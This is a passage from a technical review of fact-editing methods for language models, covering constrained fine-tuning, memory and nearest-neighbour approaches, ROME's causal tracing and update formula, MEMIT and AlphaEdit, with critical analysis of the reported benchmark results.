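Accuracy on the changed facts is only a little lower than it was with 32 facts, but accuracy on the other facts has fallen from 50% to 21%. Comparing the best block in each case, sixteen times as many changed facts caused only about four times the drop, but the model is still not much use as a store of facts. Zhu and colleagues saw a similar decline on zsRE.

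They believe the cause is limited capacity, since training one block leaves only a small part of the model free to store the new facts. This is plausible, but they don't establish it. One block of BERT-Base has about 7 million weights, which should be enough to store 512 one-word answers. The harder part may be finding a change that stores them all without disturbing the other facts. The scoring rule probably also contributes, since it can favour a large δ even when accuracy on the other facts falls sharply.

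Mixing in unmodified facts raised the mean only for block 11. The best result in this comparison, by Zhu and colleagues' own score, came from block 0 without mixing. They write, though, that mixing improved the best results by a small margin.

Mixed batches still favour the changed facts, so the paper concludes that some forgetting may be inevitable when an editor demands high accuracy on those facts, at least under a limit that treats all weights alike. The evidence that forgetting is inevitable is thin, because the model saw only about a tenth of the old sentences.

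When 32 facts are changed, the case against mixing also depends on how the runs are scored. The best mixed run on BERT-Base got 74.31% of the changed facts and 46.47% of the unmodified ones right, compared with 77.84% and 43.40% without mixing. Mixing preserved about 1,000 more old facts and lost roughly one edit, but the mean of its two accuracies was slightly lower (60.39% against 60.62%).

### Editing an explicit memory instead

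If a model keeps its facts in a separate memory, changing a fact should in principle require changing only its memory entry. Verga, Sun and colleagues designed the model FaE, described in *Facts as Experts* (2020), partly to allow such changes. Its memory holds 1.54 million triples from Wikidata. Each entry's key combines a subject and a relation, such as (Charles Darwin, born in), and its value is a list of objects, in this case only the United Kingdom.

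When the input contains a blank, FaE computes a query from the hidden state there and retrieves the entry whose key matches it best. It then combines a vector for the retrieved objects, $f$, with the transformer's own vector for the missing word, $c$:

$$q = \lambda c + (1-\lambda) f$$

The model predicts the answer from $q$. The weight $\lambda$ is the model's estimated probability that no stored fact applies. Suppose someone changes Darwin's entry from the United Kingdom to France. Then $f$ points to France, but $c$ may still point to the United Kingdom, because the transformer learned the old fact during training. Unless $\lambda$ is close to zero, the model can still predict the old answer.

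The results fit this account. When Verga and colleagues added facts the model had never seen in training to its memory, the model's accuracy on FreebaseQA, a set of trivia questions, rose from 38.7% to 48.0%. When they replaced the answers to all the test questions with plausible false ones and updated the memory to match, the model got only 30% right. They attribute the difference to the conflict between the updated memory and what the transformer had already learned.

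Zhu and colleagues repeated the test with their 32 T-REx facts. Changing only the memory gave 46.88% accuracy on these facts (15 correct). Accuracy on the other facts stayed at exactly 60.38%, which none of the fine-tuning runs achieved. They compare the 46.88% with the earlier 30%, but the two tests used different questions and different preliminary training, so the higher accuracy doesn't mean that the memory became easier to edit.

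Fine-tuning was also needed to get most of the edits right. The best trade-off came from training only the weights that connect the memory to the transformer, which raised accuracy on the changed facts to 75.00% and lowered it on the others by 3.00 points. A slightly larger δ gave 85.00% with a drop of 6.5 points. Training the last transformer block as well gave 81.25% with a much larger drop of 19.32 points.

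Zhu and colleagues conclude from this that an explicit memory doesn't necessarily make a model easier to edit. They compare FaE with BERT-Large, which can reach 77.50% on the changed facts with a drop of less than 4 points, according to their text. But their summary lists 72.80% for BERT-Large and a drop of 6.69 points. These can't both be its best result, because the figures in the text would give a mean above 62%, and the summary lists 58.75% as the best mean.

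The two figures, 77.50 and 72.80, also don't seem to come from the same runs. An average of five runs on 32 questions has to be a multiple of 0.625, and 72.80 isn't. If the summary is correct, FaE gets more of the changed facts right than BERT-Large and forgets less, so the conclusion doesn't hold.

Zhu and colleagues have not corrected the paper. The only version they have posted is dated 1 December 2020, and Google Research's entry for the paper lists no journal or conference.

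### Overriding the answer with a stored neighbour

Zhu and colleagues also tried kNN-LM, a method that works without changing the model's weights. *Generalization through Memorization* (Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method, which adds a lookup table to a trained language model. The table stores the model's internal vector for each stretch of text together with the word that followed. For a new text, kNN-LM finds the stored vectors closest to the current one and mixes the words that followed them into the model's prediction. Without further training, it reduced perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error, by 2.9 points to 15.79 on a large collection of text.

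To edit facts this way, Zhu and colleagues took sentences about the 32 changed facts and stored BERT-Base's vector for each blank along with the new object. If the vector for the blank in a test question was within a distance ε of a stored vector, they replaced the model's answer with the object stored with the nearest vector. Otherwise, they kept the model's answer.

This worked poorly at every threshold they tried. With ε at 7, the method got 3 of the 32 changed facts right and was 27.33% accurate on the unmodified facts. Constrained fine-tuning with the smallest δ, 0.001, did better on both. With ε at 12, the method got only 4 of the changed facts right, and the lookup overrode so many answers that accuracy on the unmodified facts fell to 2.29%.

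So the nearest stored sentence must usually have been about a different fact. Zhu and colleagues think this is because the test questions are worded so differently from the stored sentences. They also expect facts that share an object, such as the birthplaces of Darwin and Shakespeare, to cause problems.

"Modifying Memories in Transformer Models" concludes that fine-tuning is essential for changing facts in kNN-LM, but its experiment doesn't support a claim that strong. The version of kNN-LM it tested used a single neighbour with a fixed cutoff, while the original combines several neighbours with the model's own probabilities. A different way of computing the vectors could also have matched questions to facts more reliably.

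### What the accuracy scores leave out

Accuracy on unmodified facts reflects only the net effect of editing. If editing spoils 10% of the answers and accidentally corrects 3%, accuracy falls by only 7 points, although 13% of the answers have changed between right and wrong. De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021), in *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, argued that a model in use should keep its other predictions after an edit, including the wrong ones, because people may have analysed and tested its behaviour in detail. They therefore measured how many predictions stayed the same.

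They also tested constrained fine-tuning, changing one answer at a time. One of their models was BART, which takes a question and generates the answer word by word. The table gives their results on zsRE questions, including those for their own method, KnowledgeEditor, which trains a second neural network to predict a suitable weight change.

| Method | New answer to the edit question | New answer to human-written rewordings | Other predictions kept |
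|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, all layers | 100.0% | 98.84% | 67.55% |
| Constrained fine-tuning, all layers | 80.65% | 79.38% | 95.56% |
| Fine-tuning, first layer | 98.68% | 93.59% | 91.43% |
| Constrained fine-tuning, first layer | 81.44% | 78.21% | 92.86% |
| KnowledgeEditor | 94.65% | 92.06% | 98.73% |

When all layers were trained, the limit raised the share of predictions kept from about 68% to 96%, but it also caused about a fifth of the edits to fail. When only the first layer was trained, the limit added little protection and still lowered efficacy by 17 points, so plain fine-tuning of one layer looks like the better choice. The test was easier than the original one in some ways, because each edit concerned one answer and the new answer was always one that the model already considered fairly likely.

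De Cao and colleagues also objected that a limit on weight changes does not account for how irregularly a network's output depends on its weights, since a tiny change may alter many answers. As evidence, they trained their own editor under an L2 limit, and it preserved fewer than half of the other predictions. That is a serious problem for an editor trained this way, but weaker evidence against the method of Zhu and colleagues, which used a different norm and kept over 90% of the predictions in the same experiments.

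Average accuracy on unmodified facts can also hide damage to facts similar to the edited one. Zhu and colleagues did not test these neighbouring facts separately, although their argument about similar vectors suggests that they are the most vulnerable. If changing Darwin's birthplace to France also changed the birthplaces of 100 other people born in the United Kingdom, accuracy over 34,007 unmodified T-REx facts would fall by at most 0.3 points, which would be hard to notice next to the drops in these experiments.

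The experiments also tested only factual questions. They would not detect whether a model that kept most of its facts could have become worse at understanding a passage or judging whether a sentence is grammatical. We can't infer much about general capability from T-REx either, since its template questions are so uniform.

All the models were small and masked, so we can't tell from these results how well the method works on the much larger left-to-right models that people now want to edit. An edit to one of those has to keep working while the model writes whole sentences, which filling in a single blank doesn't test. Experiments have also grown. In 2025, Yang and colleagues tested a fine-tuning method with 100,000 edits and on models with up to 72 billion weights.

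## How direct weight editing works

ROME, a direct weight editing method, uses information about how the model recalls a fact, whereas constrained fine-tuning only limits the size of the weight change. To develop it, Meng and colleagues first ran an experiment to find which parts of GPT-2 XL matter most when it recalls a fact, then derived a formula for changing one of those parts.

### Causal tracing

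Causal tracing runs the model three times on the same prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", and compares the probability of the right answer, Seattle, across the runs.

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the experimenter saves every hidden state.
2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the input vectors of the subject's tokens. The model can no longer tell very well which building the prompt is about, so Seattle becomes less likely.
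3. In the restored run, the noise is the same, but the experimenter resets one hidden state, at one token and one layer, to its value from the clean run. The rest of the computation then continues from there.

Write $P[o]$, $P_*[o]$ and $P_{*,h}[o]$ for the probability of the right answer $o$ in the clean, corrupted and restored runs. Two differences matter:

$$\text{total effect}=P[o]-P_*[o],\qquad \text{indirect effect}=P_{*,h}[o]-P_*[o]$$

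The total effect is how much the noise lowers the probability of the correct answer. The indirect effect is how much of that drop is reversed by restoring a single clean state $h$. Repeating the restored run for every token and layer maps where the model carries the information needed for the answer.

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL already predicted correctly, using ten samples of noise for each. On average, the noise cut the probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%, a total effect they report as 18.6 points. Restoring one state at the last token of the subject, at layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 points, nearly half of the loss. (Their appendix gives the restored probability as 15.0%, which would be a recovery of only about 6.5 points.) The large effect of states in the middle of the network, at the end of the subject's name, was the new finding. States in the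 last layers at the end of the prompt also had a large effect, which is unsurprising because the model computes its prediction from them.

Restoring only what the MLP layers add to the hidden state had a peak effect of 6.6 points at the last subject token, against 1.6 for the attention layers. Both figures come from restoring ten neighbouring layers together, since restoring a single layer's contribution had almost no effect. The result therefore points to a group of neighbouring MLP layers and is weak evidence for any one of them, although ROME edits only one.

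A further test supports the role of the MLP layers. Meng and colleagues restored a hidden state as before but held the later MLP contributions for that token at their corrupted values. Clean states in the lowest layers then lost their effect, which suggests that they help only because later MLP layers process them. States in higher layers kept most of their effect. Freezing attention in the same way did not produce this pattern.

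These are averages, and some facts don't fit them. For the location of Mitsubishi Electric's headquarters, the decisive token was "Mitsubishi" rather than "Electric", the last token in the name. The results also depend on the strength of the noise. Its standard deviation was three times that of the model's input vectors, and with much weaker noise the total effect became too small for the method to distinguish between states.

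From these results, Meng and colleagues proposed that MLP layers in the middle of the network take in a representation of the subject and add what the model has memorised about it. In their account, attention in later layers then copies this information to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any one of the middle layers could store any fact. Tracing shows where information about the subject passes through the network, but researchers have since disputed whether this is a good guide to which weights to edit.

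### A matrix as a store of keys and values

Meng and colleagues treat the down-projection matrix $W$ as a linear associative memory, an idea from the 1970s. The input vector $k$ is a key, the output vector $m$ is a value, and multiplying $k$ by $W$ retrieves the value.

In the simplest case, the keys all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. The matrix

$$W=v_1k_1^\top+v_2k_2^\top+\dots$$

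then stores every pair perfectly. When it multiplies $k_2$, all the other terms vanish and the result is exactly $v_2$. But a key in GPT-2 XL has 6,400 entries, so no more than 6,400 keys can be at right angles to one another. With more keys than that, or with keys that overlap, the output for one key contains traces of the values stored under others.

Meng and colleagues therefore assume that $W$ minimises the total squared error $\lVert WK-V\rVert^2$, where the columns of $K$ are the stored keys and the columns of $V$ are their values. This is an idealisation, because pretraining lowered the loss on predicted words rather than this error. The update depends on the assumption less than the derivation suggests.

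Changing a fact means making one key, $k_*$, produce a new value, $v_*$, while changing the outputs for all other keys as little as possible.

### Choosing the key

The key has to represent the Space Needle in whatever text it appears. ROME takes the vector $k$ at the last token of the subject, in the layer to be edited, and averages it over several texts that end with the subject:

$$k_*=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}k(x_j+s)$$

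Here $s$ is the subject and each $x_j$ is a short random prefix generated by the model itself. Meng and colleagues used 20 prefixes, according to their appendix (50 according to the main text). Leaving out the prefixes lowered ROME's overall score on CounterFact from 89.2 to 86.1. For GPT-2 XL, they edited layer 18, at the centre of the MLP effect.

In a left-to-right model, the state at "Needle" can't depend on the words that follow. If the prompt begins with the subject, the key is therefore the same whether the rest of the prompt is about the tower's city, architect or height. This helps the edit generalise, because it can take effect however the prompt continues. But the new value also replaces the layer's output for prompts about any other fact about the Space Needle, not only its location.

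### Optimising the value

To find $v_*$, ROME searches for a vector $z$ that makes the model say "Paris" when $z$ takes the place of the MLP layer's output at the last subject token. It minimises

$$\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}-\log P_z\left[o^*\mid x_j+p\right]+D_{KL}\left(P_z[\,\cdot\mid p'\,]\,\Vert\,P[\,\cdot\mid p'\,]\right)$$

where $P_z$ is the model's prediction with $z$ in place and $P$ is its ordinary prediction. The first term is the usual loss on the new object $o^*$ after the edit prompt $p$, again averaged over random prefixes. The second is a KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are the same. The prompt $p'$ has the form "The Space Needle is a". If the model would normally continue with "tower", the KL term penalises a value that makes it continue with "museum" or "city".

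This term only partly solves the problem of the shared key. It protects what kind of thing the subject is, but no term in the loss protects facts such as the architect or the height. Meng and colleagues saw what they call essence drift even with the term in place. After an edit that made Microsoft the developer of the video game Sonic Drift 2, one text from the ROME-edited model described the game as a standard for Microsoft Office. It is also unclear how much weight the KL term should get. Meng and colleagues report a factor of 100 in the ROME paper, while Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, give 0.0625 as ROME's default for GPT-J.

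ROME searches for $z$ by ordinary gradient descent, using Adam with a learning rate of 0.5 and at most 20 steps. Like constrained fine-tuning, it trains on the edit prompt, so calling it an alternative to gradient descent would be misleading. Constrained fine-tuning of one down-projection matrix in GPT-2 XL adjusts 10.24 million weights, whereas ROME adjusts the 1,600 numbers in $z$ and leaves the weights unchanged at this stage. A formula then finds weights that produce the chosen vector, even if the search settled on a poor one.

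### Deriving the weight change

The remaining problem is to find a new matrix $\hat W$ that stores the new pair exactly and otherwise fits the old pairs as well as possible:

$$\min_{\hat W}\;\lVert\hat WK-V\rVert^2\quad\text{such that}\quad\hat Wk_*=v_* \tag{4}$$

Since the old matrix $W$ minimises the same error without the condition, the derivative of the error is zero there, which gives

$$WKK^\top=VK^\top$$

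To include the condition, Meng and colleagues use a Lagrange multiplier, here a vector $\Lambda$ with one entry for each entry of the output:

$$\mathcal L(\hat W,\Lambda)=\tfrac12\lVert\hat WK-V\rVert^2-\Lambda^\top(\hat Wk_*-v_*)$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $\hat W$ to zero gives

$$\hat WKK^\top=VK^\top+\Lambda k_*^\top$$

Subtracting the equation for $W$ removes the old values $V$, which is convenient because nobody knows them. With $C=KK^\top$, what remains is

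$$(\hat W-W)\,C=\Lambda k_*^\top,\qquad\text{so}\qquad\hat W=W+\Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top$$

Inserting this into the condition $\hat Wk_*=v_*$ determines $\Lambda$, and the update is complete:

$$\hat W=W+\frac{(v_*-Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*} \tag{5}$$

The vector $v_*-Wk_*$ is the gap between the value the layer should return and the one it returns now. The change to $W$ is this column of 1,600 numbers times a row of 6,400 numbers. A matrix of this form has rank one, which gives the method its name.

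Equation 5 also gives the side effects. For any other key $k'$, the layer's output moves by

$$(\hat W-W)\,k'=\frac{k_*^\top C^{-1}k'}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}\,(v_*-Wk_*)$$

Every other output therefore moves along the same line as the edited one, by some fraction of the same gap. The fraction depends on how much $k'$ overlaps with $k_*$ when the overlap is weighted by $C^{-1}$. This matrix gives little weight to directions that many keys share and a lot to directions that few keys use, so two keys can be similar before the weighting and still interfere very little. If Pike Place Market's key also resembles the Space Needle's in the directions that few keys use, its output will move towards Paris too.

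No one can list all the stored keys, so Meng and colleagues estimate $C$ from 100,000 keys that the layer computes on Wikipedia text. Multiplying $C$ by a constant leaves equation 5 unchanged, so the sample size needn't match the number of stored facts. The keys come from every kind of token, including commas and words like "the", not only from the names of subjects. ROME therefore limits the average change in the layer's output on ordinary text, which is not quite the same as protecting facts. As with the average loss in equation 2, this average can stay small while a few outputs change a great deal.

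### What each method keeps small

Write $\Delta=\hat W-W$. Because $W$ is already the best fit to the old pairs, the error in equation 4 splits into two parts:

$$\lVert\hat WK-V\rVert^2=\lVert WK-V\rVert^2+\lVert\Delta K\rVert^2$$

The first part is fixed, so ROME in effect minimises $\lVert\Delta K\rVert^2$, the total squared change in the outputs for the stored keys. Starting from this objective gives the same update without assuming that pretraining left $W$ at a perfect compromise. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents the shared objective of many direct editing methods similarly, as the error on the new facts plus $\lambda$ times the squared change in the outputs for other keys.

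This is close to the curvature constraint that Zhu and colleagues derived but couldn't make work. ROME also uses curvature, but of a simpler stand-in loss at one layer, $\tfrac12\lVert\Delta K\rVert^2$, whose second derivative with respect to each row of $\Delta$ is $C$. In GPT-2 XL, all 1,600 rows share the same $C$, which has about 41 million entries, few enough to compute in full.

To see how much the choice of constraint matters, suppose a matrix has a single row of two weights, so its output is one number. Storing the new fact, with key $k=(1,\,0.5)$, requires raising the output by 1, so the weight change $\Delta$ must satisfy $\Delta\cdot k=1$. The output for another fact, with key $k'=(0.8,\,0.6)$, should stay the same. For ROME, let $C=k'k'^\top+0.01\,I$, where the small second term represents all other text and makes $C$ invertible.

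| Rule for choosing Δ | Change Δ | L2 length of the change | Shift in the other fact's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest L∞ change | (0.67, 0.67) | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Smallest L2 change | (0.80, 0.40) | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| ROME | (2.48, −2.95) | 3.85 | 0.21 |

All three changes store the new fact exactly. The first two hardly change the weights, but they shift the other output almost as much as the edited one. ROME's change is over four times as large but shifts the other output less than a quarter as much. The two keys point in similar directions, so any small change that raises one output also raises the other. ROME raises the first weight and lowers the second, and these effects nearly cancel for $k'$.

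Constrained fine-tuning limits how far the weights move, while ROME keeps small the disturbance to stored outputs.

The first two rules in the table are fairly close to what fine-tuning would do here. Plain gradient descent on the squared error for this key moves the weights in proportion to $k$ and ends at (0.80, 0.40). Adam's first step moves both weights by the same amount, as in the L∞ row. Real fine-tuning has the further disadvantage that the gradient for a down-projection matrix sums contributions from every token position that affects the answer. These positions include "city" and "of" in the edit prompt, whose keys are probably similar for every subject. ROME's formula uses only the key at the last subject token.

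ROME can do the most damage to inputs missing from the text used to estimate $C$, because it stores the new fact in directions that ordinary text rarely uses. Suppose the example had a third key, (0.6, −0.8), that was nearly absent from that text. ROME's change would shift its output by 3.85, while the smallest L2 change would shift it by only 0.16. A limit on the weights is crude, but it covers all inputs, including those missing from the sample.

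The methods also handle difficult edits differently. FT+L strictly enforces its limit on weight changes, so the edit fails if the new fact doesn't fit within that limit. ROME strictly enforces the new value, however much disturbance this causes, and equation 5 has no term to prevent an overly destructive edit.

Some papers shorten the formula. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, give ROME's update with $k_*$ in place of $C^{-1}k_*$ and write that ROME has no explicit mechanism for preserving other facts. That would be true of the shortened formula, which gives the smallest L2 change in the table, but the original method uses $C$ to preserve other facts.

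### MEMIT: many facts, several layers

ROME inserts one fact at a time. MEMIT (Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer), which Meng and colleagues published later in 2022, computes one update for thousands of facts. Put the old keys and values in matrices $K_0$ and $M_0$, and the new ones in $K_1$ and $M_1$. The new matrix should fit all of them:

$$\min_{\hat W}\;\lVert\hat WK_0-M_0\rVert^2+\lVert\hat WK_1-M_1\rVert^2$$

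As before, $W$ already minimises the first term. Setting the derivative to zero and subtracting the equation for $W$ gives

$$\Delta=R\,K_1^\top\left(C_0+K_1K_1^\top\right)^{-1},\qquad R=M_1-WK_1 \tag{6}$$

where $R$ contains the gaps for all the new facts. The matrix $C_0=\lambda\,\mathbb E[kk^\top]$ again comes from a sample of Wikipedia text, and $\lambda$ sets how much the old keys count, typically 15,000.

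*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) identifies the main difference from ROME. Both methods aim to preserve old outputs and memorise new ones, but ROME requires the new value to hold exactly, while MEMIT only makes the error on it small. For a single fact in a single layer, one can work out the difference. Equation 6 then gives ROME's update multiplied by

$$\frac{s}{1+s},\qquad\text{where}\quad s=k_*^\top C_0^{-1}k_*$$

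In the two-weight example, with $C_0$ equal to the earlier $C$, MEMIT raises the output by 0.84 instead of 1 and shifts the other fact by 0.18 instead of 0.21. A larger $\lambda$ makes $s$ smaller, which weakens the edit but preserves more of the old behaviour. Meng and colleagues found this trade-off when they varied $\lambda$ on GPT-J. Averaged over the sampled keys, $s$ is the number of entries in a key divided by $\lambda$. For GPT-2 XL, with 6,400 entries and $\lambda$ at 20,000, this average is 0.32, and a key with that value would get only about 24% of the intended change from one layer. MEMIT's edits usually succeed, so the keys of subjects are probably rarer than those of average tokens and have a larger $s$.

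MEMIT also spreads each change over several layers. In GPT-J, these are layers 3 to 8, which causal tracing had identified as a group.

First, gradient descent finds a target $z_i$ for each fact, as in ROME. ROME's target is the output of one MLP layer, but here it is the whole hidden state at the last subject token after $L$, the final layer of the range. The search has its own norm constraint, which on GPT-J limits the L2 distance between $z_i$ and the original hidden state $h_i^L$ to at most three quarters of the norm of $h_i^L$.

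The second stage works upwards from the lowest layer. At layer $l$, the value to store is the current output plus a share of the remaining gap:

$$m_i^l=W^lk_i^l+\frac{z_i-h_i^L}{L-l+1}$$

MEMIT first assigns layer 3 a sixth of the gap. It updates this layer with equation 6 and runs the model again, because the change alters the keys and hidden states above it. It then assigns layer 4 a fifth of the remaining gap, and so on up to layer 8, which is assigned all that is left. The layers contribute equally if each update closes its full share of the gap. Any shortfall is added to the shares of the later layers, except at layer 8, because no later layer is edited.

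Meng and colleagues say they spread the change because Zhu and colleagues observed that smaller weight changes make an edited model more robust. MEMIT therefore borrows from constrained fine-tuning, and its successful edits aren't evidence that the size of a change is unimportant. However, MEMIT's formula still measures damage through outputs, not weights.

### AlphaEdit: leaving preserved outputs unchanged

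MEMIT minimizes a single sum of the errors on old and new outputs, so with enough edits it can fit the new facts by letting the old outputs change. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) removes this trade-off by allowing only weight changes that don't affect the outputs for a set of preserved keys, then fitting the new facts as well as possible within that limit.

A change $\Delta$ leaves every preserved output alone if $\Delta K_0=0$, since then $(W+\Delta)K_0=WK_0$. To find such changes, AlphaEdit splits the space of keys into perpendicular directions, the eigenvectors of $K_0K_0^\top$. The eigenvalue of each direction is the sum of the squared components of the preserved keys along it. If it is zero, no preserved key has any component there. With these directions as the columns of a matrix $\hat U$, the projection

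$$P=\hat U\hat U^\top$$

keeps the part of a vector that lies along them and discards the rest. For any $\Delta$ at all, $\Delta P K_0=0$.

In the two-weight example, the only direction at right angles to $k'=(0.8,\,0.6)$ is (0.6, −0.8). The change must be a multiple of it, and only (3, −4) raises the output for $k=(1,\,0.5)$ by 1. The other fact's output stays the same, but the change has length 5, which is longer than ROME's. If the two keys were parallel, no permitted change could store the new fact.

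The full method adds two penalties:

$$\min_{\Delta}\;\lVert(W+\Delta P)K_1-V_1\rVert^2+\lVert\Delta P\rVert^2+\lVert\Delta PK_p\rVert^2$$

Here $V_1$ contains the new values, and $K_p$ contains the keys of facts edited earlier. The last term keeps new edits from undoing old ones, which matters in sequential editing. The middle term penalises the squared L2 length of the change, so some of what constrained fine-tuning limits comes back as a preference for short changes. In the small example this penalty would dominate at full strength and allow only about 4% of the edit. The solution is

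$$\Delta P=R\,K_1^\top P\left(K_pK_p^\top P+K_1K_1^\top P+I\right)^{-1}$$

with $R=V_1-WK_1$. For comparison, Fang and colleagues write MEMIT's update for sequential editing as

$$\Delta=R\,K_1^\top\left(K_pK_p^\top+K_1K_1^\top+K_0K_0^\top\right)^{-1}$$

The code for the two differs very little. AlphaEdit computes $P$ once and reuses it for every later edit, because $P$ depends only on the preserved keys.

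Fang and colleagues prove that the projection leaves the outputs for preserved keys unchanged, but the proof requires eigenvalues of exactly zero. They note that these are rare in practice, and with 100,000 sampled keys in 6,400 dimensions there may well be none. They therefore keep every direction whose eigenvalue is below 0.01, which means $\lVert\Delta PK_0\rVert^2$ can be as large as 0.01 times the squared norm of the weight change. This is tiny for a small change, but it grows with the size of the change, and the changes add up over thousands of edits. So in practice, preservation is very good but approximate, and the size of the weight change still matters.

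The guarantee also covers only the keys in the sample. Fang and colleagues describe the sample as 100,000 fact triples from Wikipedia, but the ROME paper, the source of the procedure, describes keys from all the tokens in a random selection of articles. If the second description is right, a fact that doesn't appear in those articles has no direct protection, though it could be protected indirectly if its key lies mostly in directions that other text uses.

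Suresh and Hariharan raise two more conditions. First, the method has to find the right key for the subject, which it reads from a particular token and module. These may be the wrong ones in a model with a different architecture or tokeniser. Second, the edits have to fit within a limited set of permitted directions, which AlphaEdit fixes before the first edit. Each new fact adds a key to $K_p$, and once the projected keys of earlier edits span all the permitted directions, any further change must disturb at least one of those edits. In their tests with up to 10,000 edits, performance was stable to about 3,000 and had begun to degrade by around 5,000.

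## Head-to-head tests on single facts

Meng and colleagues compared ROME with FT and FT+L in the 2022 paper that introduced ROME. They made each edit separately to the original model, so their results don't measure any damage that builds up over many edits.

### The 2022 scores

The CounterFact tests covered 7,500 edits to GPT-2 XL and 2,000 to GPT-J. An edit counts as successful if the new object becomes more probable than the true one. The last column is the harmonic mean of the other three scores.

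| Model | Method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 30.5 |
| GPT-2 XL | FT | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 65.1 |
| GPT-2 XL | FT+L | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 | 66.9 |
| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 89.2 |
| GPT-J | No edit | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 | 23.6 |
| GPT-J | FT | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 | 25.5 |
| GPT-J | FT+L | 99.6 | 47.9 | 78.6 | 68.7 |
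| GPT-J | ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 | 91.5 |

For FT+L on GPT-2 XL, the harmonic mean is

$$\frac{3}{\frac{1}{99.1}+\frac{1}{48.7}+\frac{1}{70.3}}=66.9$$

This puts FT+L slightly ahead of FT. An ordinary mean would put FT ahead, 76.1 to 72.7, so their order depends on the formula. ROME scores much higher than both under either formula.

FT+L was still the runner-up on GPT-2 XL. MEND, which trains a second network to turn gradients into weight changes, scored 57.9. A version of MEND trained on CounterFact reached 97.0% on generalisation but only 5.5% on specificity, so it scored 14.9.

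FT+L scored 48.7% on generalisation, but the unedited model already scored 24.7%, so FT+L gained only 24 of the 75 points available. ROME gained 72. After an FT+L edit, the new object's probability exceeded the true object's by an average of 91.5 percentage points for the edit prompt, but by only 28.9 for rewordings. With ROME, the differences were 97.9 and 62.7.

On zsRE, which requires the new answer to be the model's top choice, FT+L did worse than plain fine-tuning (FT). It scored 92.3% on efficacy and 47.2% on generalisation, against 99.6% and 82.1% for FT and 99.8% and 88.1% for ROME. All three methods had specificity within about a point of the unedited model's 24.2%. The limit on weight changes therefore lowered efficacy and generalisation with almost no visible improvement in specificity, although an improvement would have been hard to detect with zsRE's unrelated questions.

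On GPT-J, specificity is 10.3% without the limit (FT) and 78.6% with it (FT+L), but the difference can't be attributed to the limit alone because FT trained layer 21 and FT+L trained layer 0. The rise from 40.4% to 70.3% on GPT-2 XL is better evidence of the limit's effect, since the two methods trained adjacent layers, 1 and 0.

### Why the limit protects neighbouring facts but costs generalisation

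Under an L∞ limit of $\delta$, a weight change $\Delta$ can move each entry $j$ of the MLP layer's output only so far:

$$|(\Delta k)_j|\le\delta\sum_i|k_i|$$

where $k$ is the key at that token position. The cap applies at every position separately. If the model needs a larger push than the cap allows at "Needle", training has to collect smaller pushes from elsewhere in the prompt, including the words "located in the city of".

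This would explain the scores. Suppose the pushes add together, and the model switches from Seattle to Paris once the total exceeds 1. Suppose also that FT+L gets 0.6 from the subject and 0.6 from the wording of the prompt, FT gets 1.2 from each, and ROME gets 1.2 from the subject and none from the wording.

| Prompt | FT+L | FT | ROME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit prompt | 1.2, Paris | 2.4, Paris | 1.2, Paris |
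| Space Needle, different wording | 0.6, Seattle | 1.2, Paris | 1.2, Paris |
| Pike Place Market, same wording | 0.6, Seattle | 1.2, Paris | 0, Seattle |

These numbers are invented, and pushes inside a real network don't simply add. But the example reproduces the pattern in which FT+L fails on the rewording, FT fails on the neighbouring fact, and ROME gets both right because its formula uses only the key at the subject's last token.

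If this account is right, tuning $\delta$ would mostly improve either generalisation or specificity while worsening the other. Results on smaller models fit that. On GPT-2 Large, with 774 million weights, FT+L had 63.0% generalisation and 61.5% specificity. On GPT-2 Medium, with 345 million, it had 68.5% generalisation and about 51% specificity, calculated from its harmonic mean of 68.0. The balance between generalisation and specificity differs a lot across the four models, but the harmonic mean stays between 66.9 and 71.2. On GPT-2 XL, a value of $\delta$ that produced scores halfway between those of FT and FT+L would have given a harmonic mean of about 70, still far below ROME's 89.2.

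### What the edited models wrote

Meng and colleagues also had the edited models write free text. One edit to GPT-2 XL changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine. After the FT+L edit, the model continued "Pierre Curie often collaborated with" by describing work with other scientists on vaccines. But when the prompt was "My favorite scientist is Pierre Curie", it still used the old fact, crediting him with discovering radium and radon.

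After the ROME edit, the model continued both openings with text about medicine. Curie collaborated with the physician Joseph Lister in one text and invented the first vaccine in the other. The model generated these false details to fit the new fact. Meng and colleagues mention this as a limitation, since an edited model will produce plausible claims with no basis in evidence.

They then prompted the models about Robert Millikan, another physicist, whom the unedited model calls an astronomer. ROME left him in astronomy and astrophysics. FT moved him to the study of the human mind. (One sentence in the paper attributes this error to FT+L, but the figure and the rest of the passage attribute it to FT.)

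Another edit placed Liberty Island in Scotland. After ROME, GPT-2 XL described the island as surrounded by Loch Lomond, and GPT-J mentioned Edinburgh's castle and a golf course. None of these details were in the edit, so the models had connected the new location with other stored facts about Scotland. FT had the same effect on GPT-2 XL, which mentioned the Loch Ness Monster and the Highlands, but after FT, GPT-J produced the phrase "Scotland Scotland Ferry".

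FT+L failed differently on each model. GPT-2 XL described the island as a university campus containing Edinburgh's medical school. This is essence drift, which ROME also showed with Sonic Drift 2. The edit had no effect on GPT-J, which described connections to Staten Island and New Jersey.

Meng and colleagues selected these texts and sometimes judge them generously. For example, they write that ROME worked well on GPT-J for an edit meant to make the musician Garth Knox a native of Frankfurt. In the text they print, his parents are from Frankfurt, but he was born and raised in Hanover.

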